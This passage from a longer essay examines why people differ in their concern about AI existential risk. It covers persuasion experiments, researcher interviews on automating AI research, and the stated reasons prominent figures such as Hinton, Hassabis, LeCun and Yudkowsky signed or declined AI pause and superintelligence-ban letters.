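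If people are less worried because they don't know the arguments, teaching them the arguments should make them more worried. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three warned about powerful technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the test could have missed a modest effect, and it could not show what months of study would do.

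The March 2026 Harvard lecture on AI and extinction had a clearer effect on newcomers. Kestin and Soares report that nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates of the risk after a short talk, a discussion and questions, and none lowered theirs. Among ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some newcomers may have felt they should agree with the speaker, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

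Before the lecture, people who knew more about the arguments were not noticeably more worried than the rest of the audience. They should have been under both explanations, whether reading causes worry or worry leads people to read. The likely reason they were not is that the event attracted worried people regardless of how much they had read.

Longer exposure to opposing arguments does not necessarily bring people closer to agreement. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger and had them examine one another's arguments. Neither side moved much towards the other. The sceptics had by then heard the case for concern at length, so they cannot have rejected it because they were unfamiliar with it.

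Well-informed researchers also disagree about what will happen once AI can do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, many because of their work on AI that improves itself, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier AI companies were. Company researchers may have seen more of what the newest models can do, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs there.

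Ignorance of the arguments therefore seems a reasonable explanation for some newcomers' lack of concern, but a poor one for the doubts of people who have studied the subject. Concern almost certainly also leads people to seek out the arguments. To measure how much each affects the other, someone would have to follow the same researchers from before they first encountered the arguments until several years later.

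### Why some prominent people did not sign

Most people who decline to sign a letter never explain why. The reasons on record come mainly from well-known people whom journalists asked, so they show what kinds of reasons people have but not how common each one is.

Some researchers do not believe that AI poses an existential danger. LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, according to Field, and has dismissed the warnings as "AI doomism". A researcher with that opinion could not honestly sign the extinction statement, but could still support a pause for other reasons, such as the spread of false information.

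Other non-signatories agreed that AI was dangerous but opposed a pause. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in May 2023 that he had not signed the pause letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*). In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" but also said he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk". He wanted companies to keep developing AI while putting comparable resources into safety.

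Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought a pause could do harm. He argued that it would bind only the people who agreed to it, that nobody could monitor it, and that chips would keep improving while it lasted. When it ended, many more people would own enough computing power to build dangerous systems, and the few leading companies would have lost their chance to coordinate. His example was a ten-year pause, and his argument is much weaker against the six-month pause in the letter. He signed the extinction statement two months after the letter because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea that there was no risk.

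Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because, he wrote in TIME, it was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". He respected the people who signed and thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing. LeCun did not sign either, so treating non-signatories as a single group would combine sharply opposed views.

Zvi Mowshowitz signed both the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement, but he declined to sign the earlier pause letter because he thought it was deeply flawed. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, he writes that he was wrong to welcome the letter at all. He thinks opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who warns about future AI, as if they had all wanted to stop AI development in 2023.

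The same article describes an argument with Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the superintelligence statement. Ball thought that enforcing it would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. He also feared that banning the technology until it was proved safe would block the research needed to prove it. Nine months later, while working at OpenAI, he signed Pacing the Frontier. Mowshowitz quotes him as explaining that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent". His new job may have influenced him, but the two decisions are consistent because the later letter asked only for preparation.

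*Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a statement that its organisers circulated to alignment researchers, most of them outside the leading companies. Some who supported a ban still objected to this particular statement and declined to sign, and the organisers wrote a long reply to their objections.

Distrust of the organisers and the other signatories is harder to separate from disagreement about the danger. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) collects objections from researchers in AI ethics, including the familiar suspicion that some signatories wanted to hold back competitors. Joanna Bryson called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Others pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. But nearly all the critics also thought that the letters neglected present harms, so many would probably have refused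 to sign the same words from an organiser they trusted. It is also unclear how many of them were invited to sign.

A person's job can keep them from signing a letter even if their employer doesn't forbid it. Meyer noted that Hinton was reluctant to criticise companies while he worked for Google, which could have kept him from signing the pause letter even if he had liked it. But when he gave China as his reason for not signing, he had already resigned and no longer had to protect Google. He later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, though China could ignore a prohibition as easily as a pause, so either his opinion changed or his old job had mattered more than he said.

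Chief executives have the most obvious conflict of interest. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* reports that its author personally offered the superintelligence statement to the head of every American frontier AI company, and that none signed. Their absence is stronger evidence than a missing name usually is, because they were asked. Several had signed the extinction statement, so disbelief in the danger is an unlikely reason. They may have thought a prohibition unworkable, or they may not have wanted to promise to stop their own work.

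Among ordinary employees, a missing signature means much less. On the day Pacing the Frontier came out, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories with the number of people on LinkedIn who listed each company as their employer. In his figures, which Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, or about 4 percent of 26,000 people overall. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the letter, so fear of their employer is a poor explanation for why most of the non-signers there did not sign.
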